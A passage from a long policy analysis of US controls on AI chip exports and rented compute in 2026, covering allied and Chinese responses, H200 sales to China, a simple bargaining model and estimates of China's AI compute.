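A Chinese company could also design its own AI chip and pay a foreign factory such as TSMC to make it. BIS had tried to prevent this in January 2025 with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, which requires chip factories and packaging companies to presume that certain advanced logic chips are AI chips that need a licence. They can overcome the presumption if BIS has approved the designer or treats it as "authorized", or in some cases if they vouch for the characteristics of the finished chip.

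The November rule removes the second option for designers located in, or with a parent company in, a D:1, D:4 or D:5 country or one of the five newly listed countries. These designers generally have to be approved or authorised. A Singapore company designing an advanced chip unrelated to AI may therefore need BIS's approval before TSMC can deliver it. A separate provision requires a licence, whatever the destination, for advanced AI chips made for a designer that is neither approved nor authorised.

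This is a licence requirement, although The Straits Times describes it as a ban on Chinese designers using foreign factories. BIS will probably refuse most Chinese applications. Israel, an American partner that helped to found Pax Silica, may be among the first to suffer. Holland & Knight notes that Israeli designers cannot qualify as authorised and will face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them. Under an April rule, BIS (2026) treats designers from more favoured countries as authorised for 180 days if they apply for approval by 31 December.

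### Threats to governments

BIS also warns governments that the Commerce Department will monitor "countries that tolerate evasion" of the rule and consider import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status under the export rules. The department may also put the people and companies involved on the Entity List or temporarily forbid exports to them.

BIS does not define what counts as tolerating evasion. A government could be at fault for ignoring evidence, investigating too slowly or having no law against renting chips to Chinese companies. No ally had such a duty before, and most would need new legislation to take it on. The vagueness gives Washington room to bargain, because governments that do not know what would satisfy it have a reason to offer more.

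BIS can tighten export rules on its own authority, but the 2018 act does not cover imports. Import restrictions would have to be imposed under another law, such as Section 232 or Section 301, which would require a separate investigation. But the threat matters to countries such as Malaysia and Thailand, which sell a lot of electronics to the United States and are still negotiating over their tariffs.

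### The end of the Diffusion Rule

The same document finally repealed the Diffusion Rule. The repeal removed the three groups of countries, the worldwide licence requirement, the control on model weights and the special approvals for datacentres. BIS kept its jurisdiction over foreign-made chips and an exemption for some manufacturing. The government had already promised not to enforce the rule, but exporters no longer have to worry that it might do so later.

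The change is mostly good for Poland, because the new rule sets no limit on how many chips Polish companies can buy. Its effect on Singapore is less clear, because companies there now need a licence for even a few chips, while the old rule would have let them place small orders without one. Washington has given up deciding how much computing power each country may have and instead asks who will use it. This better fits the stated purpose of keeping American chips from China, but it requires far more information about private customers in allied countries.

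### Singapore's response

Singapore said within hours that it was studying the rule, talking to affected companies and exploring how to secure "trusted access" for them. Its digital minister, Josephine Teo, met Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, on 17 November. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong offered to help American officials check companies in Singapore, and said the two governments were working out "a mechanism where America can do its own enforcement", according to CNA. His deputy, Gan Kim Yong, said the government was also reviewing its own monitoring and regulations.

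This goes further than Singapore's position in February 2025, when Tan See Leng, a trade minister, told parliament that Singapore had no legal obligation to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, though it expected companies to take them into account. He was answering questions about Nvidia, which billed about 22 per cent of its revenue to Singapore. CNA's *Singapore does not condone businesses who use local ties* reports that he explained that multinationals often pay their bills there, and that chips physically delivered to Singapore made up less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's revenue. That was a good answer to suspicions about smuggling through the port, but it doesn't address a Singapore company that buys chips for datacentres elsewhere in the region, as Megaspeed did.

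On 1 December Jacob Helberg of the State Department tried to reassure Singapore, telling reporters that "trustworthy entities will continue to get access to American technology" and that Washington wanted Singapore to set the standard for trusted AI datacentres. He also praised Singapore's cooperation with the new rule, as The Straits Times' *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres* reports.

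Singapore remained on the list, and Helberg offered no quota, deadline or presumption of approval. He also acknowledged that export controls are the responsibility of the Commerce Department, not his own, so his assurance is a sign of goodwill from a department that does not issue the licences. Singapore had already offered American officials a way to enforce US law on its territory. How quickly BIS approves Singaporean companies' applications will be the first test of what the country gets in return.

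Companies in Singapore expect little immediate harm. Singtel, the national telecoms company, rents out Nvidia chips mainly to public agencies and researchers in Singapore. It had already installed four of the six megawatts it planned, so only the last two depend on new licences. Digital Realty, an American datacentre company, told The Business Times that it might have an advantage over local operators, but it will have to choose customers for its next site more carefully.

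### Malaysia and the rest of the region

Most analysts think Malaysia has the most to lose, because it has gained the most from the region's datacentre boom. Its government had begun to tighten supervision before the rule appeared. The week before, the trade minister said datacentres would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). This would partly fill the gap in Malaysia's 2025 permit rule, which does not cover chips that stay in the country. The power figures could help reveal datacentres that under-report their chips, since their electricity use would look too high. But the disclosures would not show who was renting the chips, which BIS now wants to know.

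Lim Siew Khee, an analyst at the brokerage CGS International, expects investment in AI datacentres to slow into 2027, particularly in Malaysia and Thailand, while companies wait to see how BIS will handle licence applications. Demand from local businesses and governments should keep other datacentre projects going. American cloud companies can continue to build without licences, but they too can no longer rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese customers. The projects most at risk are those of local companies that expected to fill their buildings with Chinese tenants, because these companies need BIS's permission both to buy the chips and to rent them out.

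## China's response

China has answered American chip policy with protests, export controls on minerals, laws against companies that obey American rules, and a new international AI organisation. It has also refused most of the Nvidia chips that Washington was willing to sell it. Those sales make it harder for the United States to ask allies to give up business with China.

### Controls on minerals

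China dominates the supply of several minerals used in chips and weapons. In 2025 it produced 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, about 80 per cent of its natural graphite and 36 per cent of its mined antimony, according to US government estimates cited in The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. It is also the largest refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals, with an average share of about 70 per cent, according to The Standard.

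In December 2024 China banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States, apparently in retaliation for the Biden administration's wider controls on chip technology and equipment. China imposed export controls on seven rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, motors and electronics, in April 2025, after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world.

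On 9 October 2025 China extended its controls to goods made in other countries. Geopolitechs' *Chinese Top Trade Expert* describes this as the first time China's Commerce Ministry had used its power outside the country over dual-use items (those with civilian and military uses). According to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures*, the rule covered foreign technology if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of its value, or $28.60 for a GB300 chip at the $28,600 price used earlier. Like the American foreign direct product rule, it could have required a company in Taiwan or the Netherlands to get a foreign government's permission before selling its own product.

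The timing suggests that China was responding to BIS, which ten days earlier had extended its blacklists to any company at least half owned by listed firms. China's October rule included a similar ownership test. Trump threatened a 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods and a ban on exports of critical software, but at the end of October he and Xi Jinping agreed a truce in Busan, South Korea. China suspended the October controls and its ban on mineral exports to the United States for about a year, and Washington delayed its ownership rule, as the law firm Clark Hill's *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls* (2025) explains.

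This is the clearest case of a Chinese countermeasure changing American export policy. China gave up a rule it had issued less than a month earlier, and in exchange the United States halted one issued ten days before China's. China kept its April controls on rare earths, but the American licence requirements for AI chips also stayed in place, so restricting minerals did not get China better access to the chips.

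China has since briefly extended both suspensions. The pause on the October controls now ends on 10 January 2027, when the trade truce also expires, and the pause on the export ban on gallium and other minerals ends on 27 January. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told Voice of America (*China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*, 2026) that general licensing requirements and a ban on exports to American military users remain in place.

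### Penalties for obeying American rules

In May 2025 BIS issued guidance against using advanced Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend series, anywhere in the world. BIS presumed that the chips' makers had broken American export rules. China's Commerce Ministry replied that any organisation or individual that helped implement the guidance might be breaking Chinese law, according to SHINE's *China calls US attempt to ban Chinese chips 'unilateral bullying and protectionism'*. A Malaysian datacentre company could therefore risk American penalties for using Huawei chips and Chinese penalties for rejecting them to comply with the guidance.

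China strengthened this threat in April 2026 with two decrees from the State Council, its cabinet. Decree 834 covers supply chain security, and Decree 835 covers foreign laws that China thinks reach too far beyond their countries' borders. *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, found that the decrees mostly organise and expand powers China had built up since 2020.

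On 30 November 2026 three American government departments warned companies about these decrees and four later ones. Tulsa Today's *Risk to Businesses in China* (2026) reproduces the warning. Under Decree 835, companies could face fines, lawsuits or the seizure of their assets for complying with American export controls. Decree 834 could expose them to penalties for routine checks on their suppliers. Another decree could let Chinese companies use foreign chip designs without the owners' consent.

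Decree 835 could conflict directly with the November rule on rented computing power. A datacentre operator that cut off a Chinese customer to comply with the November rule might be at risk in China if it had staff or assets there.

So far China has used the decree against Europe. In May its Justice Ministry ruled that an EU subsidy investigation into Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, was an improper use of foreign law, according to *China new rules on supply chain security*, by the law firm Linklaters. China used the decree against an EU investigation again in August. The American warning cites no company that China has punished for obeying chip controls.

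China took other measures against American companies in 2026, but most had different causes. In August it tightened controls on drone parts and put six American organisations on a countermeasures list, in response to actions by the American telecoms regulator and the Department of Homeland Security. The Commerce Ministry called its response "generally restrained", according to Global Times' *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained* (2026). On 30 November it announced that some humanoid robots would need export licences, which The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* links to American restrictions on robots.

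The ministry says that its new laws are "defensive in nature" and do not target any country. It argues in Global Times' *China firmly opposes US 'business risk advisory'* that American sanctions are the real source of risk for companies. The three American departments argue that companies should not have to choose between obeying American law and protecting their staff and investments from Beijing. Companies in allied countries face the same choice, although their own governments did not write the laws involved.

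### American chips for China

While Washington was asking other countries to keep AI chips from China, it was allowing Nvidia to sell some there. In mid-2025 it cleared sales of the H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market, and Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of the revenue. In December Trump said Nvidia could also sell the H200, which is about six times as powerful, with the government taking a 25 per cent share.

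BIS set the terms on 15 January 2026 in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). It had previously presumed that it would deny licences for such chips. It now considers them case by case if they meet several conditions:

- **Performance:** the chip's TPP must be below 21,000 and its memory must deliver less than 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 has a TPP of 15,832 and a memory speed of 4,800. The newer B200, at about 36,000 TPP, is too powerful.
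- **Volume:** total shipments of a product to China and Macau cannot exceed half the number shipped to customers for use in the United States. If American customers have received 800,000 H200s, Nvidia can send up to 400,000 to China.
- **Supply:** the exporter must certify that the sale will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from chips for American users.
- **Testing:** an independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States must check the chips there before export. It can test a sample from each batch.
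- **Customers:** the buyer must screen anyone who will use the chips over a network, and the exporter must list remote users from China, Russia and six other places.

The volume limit will stop growing once American customers stop buying H200s, so it favours sales of a chip that is still popular in the US.

BIS offers this treatment only for chips exported from the United States. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so they have to cross the Pacific twice to reach China. The stop in the United States allows for the testing and lets Washington collect its 25 per cent through the January tariff on imported AI chips.

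Jeffrey Kessler of BIS said that selling the H200 "under controlled conditions will strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. Jensen Huang had spent months lobbying for the sales, arguing that keeping American chips out of China would help Chinese competitors. Critics in Congress and former Biden officials replied that the chips would help China catch up in AI and strengthen its armed forces.

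BIS may now treat a Chinese company more favourably in China than in allied countries, which is a difficulty for those allies. The table shows the starting point for licence applications if Alibaba wanted American computing power.

| Alibaba's plan | How BIS treats it in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Buy H200s for a datacentre in China | case-by-case review |
| Buy H200s for a subsidiary in Singapore | presumption of denial |
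| Buy B300s for a datacentre in China | presumption of denial |
| Rent more than 12 million TPP in Malaysia | case-by-case review |
| Rent the same amount in Texas | no licence needed |

By May 2026 Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 Nvidia H200s each, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. The 75,000 chips allowed to one company have a combined total processing performance (TPP) of nearly 1.2 billion, about 99 times what a Malaysian datacentre can rent to Chinese companies without a licence.

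BIS could answer that the rented chips may be newer and that it examines both kinds of deal. But the Malaysian operator can disconnect a customer who misuses its chips, while the US cannot recover an H200 sold to China. Asian companies raised a similar objection in 2024, when American firms could still sell chips to Huawei, and the H200 policy strengthened it.

### Why few of the H200s arrived

Nvidia had not delivered a single H200 under the new licences by mid-May 2026. China had agreed in January to import several hundred thousand, but the buyers pulled back after guidance from their government. Reuters' sources attributed the guidance to unspecified changes on the American side. Chinese officials also reportedly worried that someone could tamper with the chips while they were in the United States. China's internet regulator had raised a similar concern in July 2025, when it summoned Nvidia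 over alleged "backdoors" in the H20.

Beijing also wanted to protect demand for Chinese chips. It barred state-funded datacentres from using foreign AI chips and made companies seek approval for each H200 purchase from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency. The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, called the imports a "sovereign decision" for China and said its officials were "very committed to domestic production", according to The Standard.

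Chinese chipmakers cannot yet meet demand from the country's AI companies. Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* reports on a leaked transcript in which Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told investors that he had wanted 200,000 Huawei chips to train a leading model and been allocated 16,000. According to the transcript, Huawei could make about 750,000 chips that year for all of China's AI companies. DeepSeek has not confirmed that the transcript is genuine, but the company had already failed to train an earlier model on Huawei chips and gone back to Nvidia's.

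This shortage probably explains why Beijing relented slightly. By August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s on the mainland. Their combined total was about 5 per cent of the 400,000 or more that the two companies and Alibaba were cleared to buy in January. (Tom's Hardware gives 2.5 per cent because it counts only one of the two deliveries.) Chinese companies increasingly use domestic chips to run finished models, so a small supply of H200s for training helps them without taking much business from Huawei.

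Chinese regulators directed most of the remaining chips to Hong Kong, which lacks the datacentre capacity for them. Nvidia's stock of about 500,000 H200s would need 625 megawatts, more than the total capacity of Hong Kong's datacentres, which is about 581 megawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the three months to 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said it had stopped shipping them and had no current plans to resume, but gave no reason. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong by then, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Most were probably still unsold, because if an H200 costs $25,000, the quarter's sales come to about 96,000 chips.

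### Chinese chips and models for other countries

China's chip shortage also limits what it can offer abroad. Huawei offered the UAE only a few thousand older chips in 2025. If it could supply only 8 per cent of the chips DeepSeek wanted, it probably had few to spare for foreign governments. Evidence of a large export sale is hard to find, and for now China's best response to American chip diplomacy is to offer other governments something else.

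Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are easier to export. The Chinese developer does not have to supply hardware for each new customer, who can run the model on Nvidia chips. Uzbekistan wanted this combination of American chips and cheaper Chinese models. US chip controls do little to prevent it, except in countries that cannot get enough chips.

Once users have downloaded a Chinese open-weight model, neither Beijing nor the developer can withdraw it. This is an advantage over the American models that Europeans briefly lost access to in June 2026, although users still depend on China for new versions. China can also compete on price in cloud services, as it has done in Southeast Asia, but customers who rent computing power from a Chinese company depend on it much as Europeans depend on American cloud providers.

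### The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025 and launched it in Shanghai a year later. Representatives of 29 countries, including China, signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended. When China ratified the agreement in November, its Foreign Ministry counted 38 members, according to *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization, With 38 Founding Members* (Mchunu, 2026). The Standard put the number at 37 in late November, with Vietnam among the newer members.

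Under the agreement, WAICO is an independent intergovernmental organisation meant to make AI safe, fair and beneficial and promote international cooperation on governing it (Gokce, 2026, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*). Xi presented it as an answer to "the call of the Global South". Guterres told the conference that "a handful of countries or a handful of companies" could not govern AI, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*. He gave WAICO some international standing by calling it a natural development of an earlier Chinese initiative.

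The most specific benefit so far is training. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). That is 1,000 places a year, or about 27 a year for each of 37 members if they took every place. The Foreign Ministry says WAICO will concentrate on practical cooperation and building skills in poorer countries. Neither the ministry nor Xi announced a quota of chips or computing power for members.

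Many members of the World AI Cooperation Organization already need American licences for AI chips. The table sorts some of the founders listed in Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries signing up*.

| US licensing for AI chips | WAICO founders |
|---|---|
| required, with a presumption of denial | Belarus, Cuba, Russia, Venezuela |
| required since 2023 | Kazakhstan, Oman, Uzbekistan |
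| required since November 2026 | Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia |
| not required | Kenya, Senegal, South Africa |

Three of the five countries that BIS named in November had joined WAICO as founders in July, but there is little reason to think BIS was punishing them for it. BIS said it named the five because of the risk of diversion. The other two, Singapore and Thailand, were not founders, and Kenya and South Africa joined without losing access.

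Joining WAICO commits Malaysia to much less than its trade agreement with the United States would. The trade agreement, which Malaysia has not ratified, would require it to match American export controls. WAICO offers Malaysia training and a voice in discussions, and its published aims do not include giving up American technology. Kazakhstan belongs to both WAICO and Pax Silica for similar reasons. WAICO is easy to join, but it cannot replace the chips that Washington might withhold.

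### The reply to the November rule

BIS released its rule on rented computing power on 16 November 2026, three days before Trump was due to meet Xi in Shenzhen. The next day, China's Commerce Ministry accused Washington of interfering in trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries, and said China would take countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*. Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips* quotes Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun as calling the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction".

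BIS argues that its controls on rental should match those on shipment, because renting gave Chinese companies computing power they could not lawfully buy. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said the rule closed loopholes that China had exploited for years, according to Voice of America's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*.

The Chinese ministries also said that the rule broke an understanding between the two presidents. The evidence for this is mixed. In February, Washington shelved several technology restrictions, including limits on Chinese hardware in American datacentres, to prepare for Trump's visit to Beijing (Semafor, *Trump administration holds off on China tech curbs*, 2026). But Greer said after the Beijing summit in May that the two sides had not discussed chip controls there. China may have expected further restraint without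 having been promised it.

At the Shenzhen summit, Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, issued a joint declaration on global security on 19 November but reached no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026).

After Trump returned to Washington the next day, a reporter asked him whether he might relax the ban on chip exports to China. He said the two countries were discussing "a very comprehensive deal". He added, "We want only older chips, and we don't mind if none go", according to AsiaOne's *Trump says only older chips should be sold to China* (2026). He also repeated Huang's argument that China would make its own chips if the United States did not sell to it.

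The remark fits the January rule, which allows sales of the H200 but not of the newer B200. Trump did not define "older", and the word could come to cover more powerful chips as Nvidia releases new ones. BIS's limit of 21,000 TPP, however, stays the same until the agency changes it.

China could easily have retaliated by letting its suspension of the ban on gallium and other minerals end as scheduled on 27 November. It extended the suspension three days before that date. A subsidiary of China Southern Airlines then agreed to buy 50 Boeing aircraft, which helped to meet a pledge from the May summit. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Commerce Ministry, told Bloomberg that American agencies had "different practices" and that China was having "some patience" while Washington decided what it wanted. He added that China had "many options".

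Xi has reasons to wait. He wants stable relations with Washington before a Communist Party leadership congress in 2027, and the rule's effect on Chinese companies will depend on how strictly BIS enforces it. Trump had also persuaded Nvidia to bring back Huang, who returned as chief executive within two weeks of resigning. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, thought this reassured Beijing that Trump still believed in selling technology to China. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said China was keeping the chip dispute separate from the trade truce, while retaining "a re-escalation switch" in case Washington went further.

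The dispute may not stay separate from the trade talks for long. On 25 November Washington proposed a 20 per cent tariff on Chinese goods, in line with its existing agreement with Beijing, and warned that it could double the rate if talks collapsed, according to The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms*. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Florida in December. If they do not extend the truce, China can let its suspensions of mineral controls expire in January, which would restore the controls without a new announcement.

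## Evidence on whether the pressure works

American pressure can be judged by whether allies concede, whether China gets less compute and whether allies look for other suppliers. It could succeed on one of these measures and fail on another. Malaysia, for example, might accept every condition on its datacentres while Chinese companies found the same chips elsewhere. Conditions that held China back for a few years might also persuade Malaysia to switch to Chinese chips later.

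### How control of a hub becomes pressure

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman gave the best-known account of this kind of power in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). They argue that global networks for finance and data tend to grow around a few hubs, because new users gain most by joining where others already are. A government with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon" effect) or cut users off (the "chokepoint" effect). One of their examples is SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks. American officials searched its records for terrorist finance after 2001, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure.

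The US can withhold AI chips from other countries by refusing export licences. The customer checks in the November 2026 rule could also show the US Bureau of Industry and Security who rents computing power in those countries. But withholding chips works more slowly than cutting a bank off from international payments, because existing datacentres keep running.

### A simple bargaining condition

A government deciding whether to accept an American demand can compare its cost with what refusal would probably cost. It should comply if:

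C < p × (V − A)

Here C is the cost to the country of meeting the demand, V is the value of American chips to the country, A is the value of its best alternative, and p is the chance that Washington will cut off the chips if the country refuses.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose American chips are worth $10 billion to a country and the best alternative is worth $2 billion, so a cutoff would cost the country $8 billion. Washington demands something that would cost it $5 billion. If the chance of a cutoff is 80 per cent, refusing has an expected cost of 0.8 × $8 billion, or $6.4 billion. That is more than the cost of complying, so the country should comply.

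| Situation | Best alternative | Chance of a cutoff after refusing | Most the country should concede | Accept a $5 billion demand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $2 billion | 80 per cent | $6.4 billion | yes |
| Better alternative | $5 billion | 80 per cent | $4 billion | no |
| Doubtful threat | $2 billion | 50 per cent | $4 billion | no |
| Unreliable promise | $2 billion | 80 per cent, and 20 per cent even after complying | $4.8 billion | no |

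The last row needs a small change to the formula. If Washington might cut the country off even after it complies, with probability q, then complying only lowers the risk from p to q:

C < (p − q) × (V − A)

Episodes such as the June 2026 restriction on European access to Anthropic's Fable model make allies think Washington is more likely to withdraw access in future, so it can demand less from them in return for its next promise.

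Some countries also have more to lose than others by agreeing to American demands. Taiwan has its own reasons to keep AI servers from China, so it gives up relatively little by matching American controls. A country whose companies have staff and assets in China risks Chinese penalties if it does the same. Countries give up almost nothing by signing a non-binding declaration, such as Pax Silica's.

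### Whether allies concede

Governments have made many promises, but it is hard to tell how many they made because of pressure over chips. The UAE produced investment plans to get the licences it needed, but Japan and South Korea, which needed no licences, promised hundreds of billions of dollars under the threat of tariffs. Successful threats also leave little evidence, because Washington never has to carry them out.

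Companies provide clearer evidence because they react faster. Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent in early November 2026 after American officials expressed concern, according to *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. ChinaTalk also cites a Financial Times report that TSMC and Samsung began pausing some chip shipments to Chinese companies, including ByteDance and Baidu, after the new rule.

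The bargaining condition helps explain these decisions. Oracle gave up one contract, but a dispute with Washington could have endangered a much larger business. Singapore's government also moved quickly, offering within days to help American officials enforce the rule. Malaysia's trade agreement would require far more, including alignment with every American export control in force, and Malaysia still has not ratified it. These few cases suggest that Washington gets results fastest when it makes narrow demands of governments and companies that depend heavily on it.

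### How much computing power China has

Researchers usually convert AI chips into H100 equivalents by comparing their peak speeds on 8-bit numbers. This ignores memory, so it undervalues chips such as Nvidia's H20, which is slow at calculation but good at running trained models.

In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated China's compute at 2.8 million H100 equivalents by adding up legal purchases, Chinese production, smuggled chips and rented compute. The first two figures come largely from company sales data. The other two come from simulations that draw thousands of random values for each unknown, such as the number of foreign datacentres with undisclosed Chinese customers.

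| Source of compute | ChinaTalk, April 2026 | 90 per cent range | Other estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal foreign purchases | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | |
| Chinese production | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | Epoch AI: 660,000 by the end of 2025 |
| Rented abroad | 1 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million | IFP: 1 million in 2026 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | IFP: 4.6 million in 2026 |

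ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis* reached almost the same total by estimating how much computing Chinese AI systems do. It put this at about 558,000 H100 equivalents, then assumed that only 20 per cent of China's chips are in use at any moment, which gives a total of 2.8 million. The total would be 5.6 million with 10 per cent in use and 1.9 million with 30 per cent. The agreement between the two methods is weak support for the total, because a country short of chips would have good reason to keep more than a fifth of them in use.

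### Rented compute

The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimates that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Business Standard. ServerNews' Russian report *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* gives the underlying numbers. Chinese companies would rent 1 million of their 4.6 million H100 equivalents in 2026 (22 per cent) and 2.8 million of 8.8 million in 2027 (32 per cent). IFP made this forecast before BIS issued the November rule.

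ChinaTalk estimated the rented share of China's compute at more than a third in April and about a fifth in November. The estimated share fell because a new model produced a much higher figure for China's total compute. ChinaTalk's estimate of the rented amount rose slightly, to about 1.2 million H100 equivalents. All three estimates of the rented amount are close to 1 million, so the estimates differ mostly in how much compute China has in total.

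Rented chips are also more useful than the total suggests. They are newer than most chips in China and sit in larger clusters, so ChinaTalk estimates that they make up about a third of the compute suitable for training the most advanced models. Three datacentres in Johor, Malaysia, hold about 94 per cent of the overseas compute that researchers have traced to sites linked to Chinese tenants. Smaller rentals are harder to find, so the true distribution is probably less concentrated. Still, BIS could affect much of the known supply by enforcing its rule at a few datacentres.

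Rentals from American cloud companies are even harder to estimate. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* points out that these companies hold about 16 million of the 20 million H100 equivalents sold since 2022, and do not publish how much they rent to Chinese customers. Each 1 per cent of their holdings rented to Chinese customers would be 160,000 H100 equivalents, and 6 per cent would be nearly as much as ChinaTalk's April estimate for all rented compute.

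### Smuggled chips

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The paper examines both the diversion of chips and their resale.

At the selling end, Epoch collected indictments and news reports about missing or diverted chips. These covered nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents, about half of them from one case involving the server maker Supermicro. It then allowed for false allegations, chips that never reached China and undetected smuggling. Its central assumption is that investigators find about a quarter of the trade, but it considers anything from 10 to 80 per cent plausible. The resulting median estimate is about 530,000 H100 equivalents.

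To estimate smuggling from the buying end, Epoch multiplied the likely number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each one sells, then added an allowance for buyers who do not use dealers. The result was about 700,000 chips. The two results support each other only partly, because some cases appear in both sets of evidence. ChinaTalk's smuggling estimate is not fully independent of Epoch's, because both build on earlier work by the Center for a New American Security.

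Customs records provide a separate check on smuggling estimates. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. If the servers behind the $3.2 billion gap had as much computing power per dollar as those in the Supermicro case, they would represent about 180,000 H100 equivalents. Differences in how the two countries classify goods could explain part of the gap, but the gap still makes a very low smuggling estimate harder to believe.

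### Horinger and Colossus 2

In November 2026 Epoch AI compared one of China's largest AI datacentres, Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, with the largest in the United States, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The table uses the figures in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* and *Colossus 2*.

| | Horinger | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| H100 equivalents | 81,000 | 1,112,000 |
| Power for computing equipment | 170 MW | 946 MW |
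| Estimated cost | $6.4 billion | $35.8 billion |
| H100 equivalents per megawatt | 476 | 1,175 |
| H100 equivalents per $1 million | 13 | 31 |

Horinger has about 7 per cent of Colossus 2's computing power. Huawei needs about two and a half times as much electricity and money to provide the same computing power. China has plenty of electricity, so the scarcity of good chips is a more serious problem than the extra power use.

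Epoch AI's researchers measured Horinger's cooling equipment in satellite images, calculated how much heat it could remove and used this to estimate the site's power supply. They then inferred from Huawei's sales which chips were probably inside. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that their figure of 286 megawatts of cooling capacity for four buildings, one not yet operating, is close to the substation's capacity (304 megawatts) and roughly in line with the backup generators' (230 megawatts). The power estimate is therefore fairly secure, but the computing estimate is less certain because the images cannot show the chips.

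The comparison shows only what Huawei can build with its own chips. Chinese companies can also use the compute they rent abroad, which is more than a dozen times Horinger's.

### National shares, and what allies contributed

Since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States, about 10 per cent in China and the remaining 18 per cent in all other countries, according to Epoch AI's analysis of customs and production data. Epoch AI counts chips by where they are, so the chips that Chinese companies rent in Johor count as Malaysian.

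A Chinese official said that the country's AI computing capacity reached 2,592 exaflops (billions of billions of operations a second) at the end of September 2026, up 146 per cent in a year, according to 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026). That equals the computing power of about 2.6 million H100 chips if the figure refers to operations on 16-bit numbers, or 1.3 million if it refers to 8-bit ones. The controls have clearly not stopped this growth, but they may have slowed it.

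Allies seem to have contributed most to China's shortage of AI chips through their controls on chipmaking machines and memory. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 per cent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Chinese suppliers will provide in 2028, Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. Dutch and Japanese machines and Korean memory could close much more of that gap than anything Chinese companies can make soon. But some of the gap would exist without any controls, because Nvidia had a long head start. Chinese AI developers are also short of money, as Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Congress in April 2026.

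Chinese models lag American ones by less than the gap in compute would suggest. IFP estimates, according to ServerNews, that the United States has about 16 times as much compute for training AI as China, but that the best Chinese models are only six and a half months behind. Epoch AI found an average lag of seven months, with a range of four to 14. IFP attributes the short lag partly to distillation, in which developers train a model on the answers of a better one. Distillation takes little compute, so Chinese models could keep up even if American officials succeed in limiting China's compute.

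### Whether allies look elsewhere

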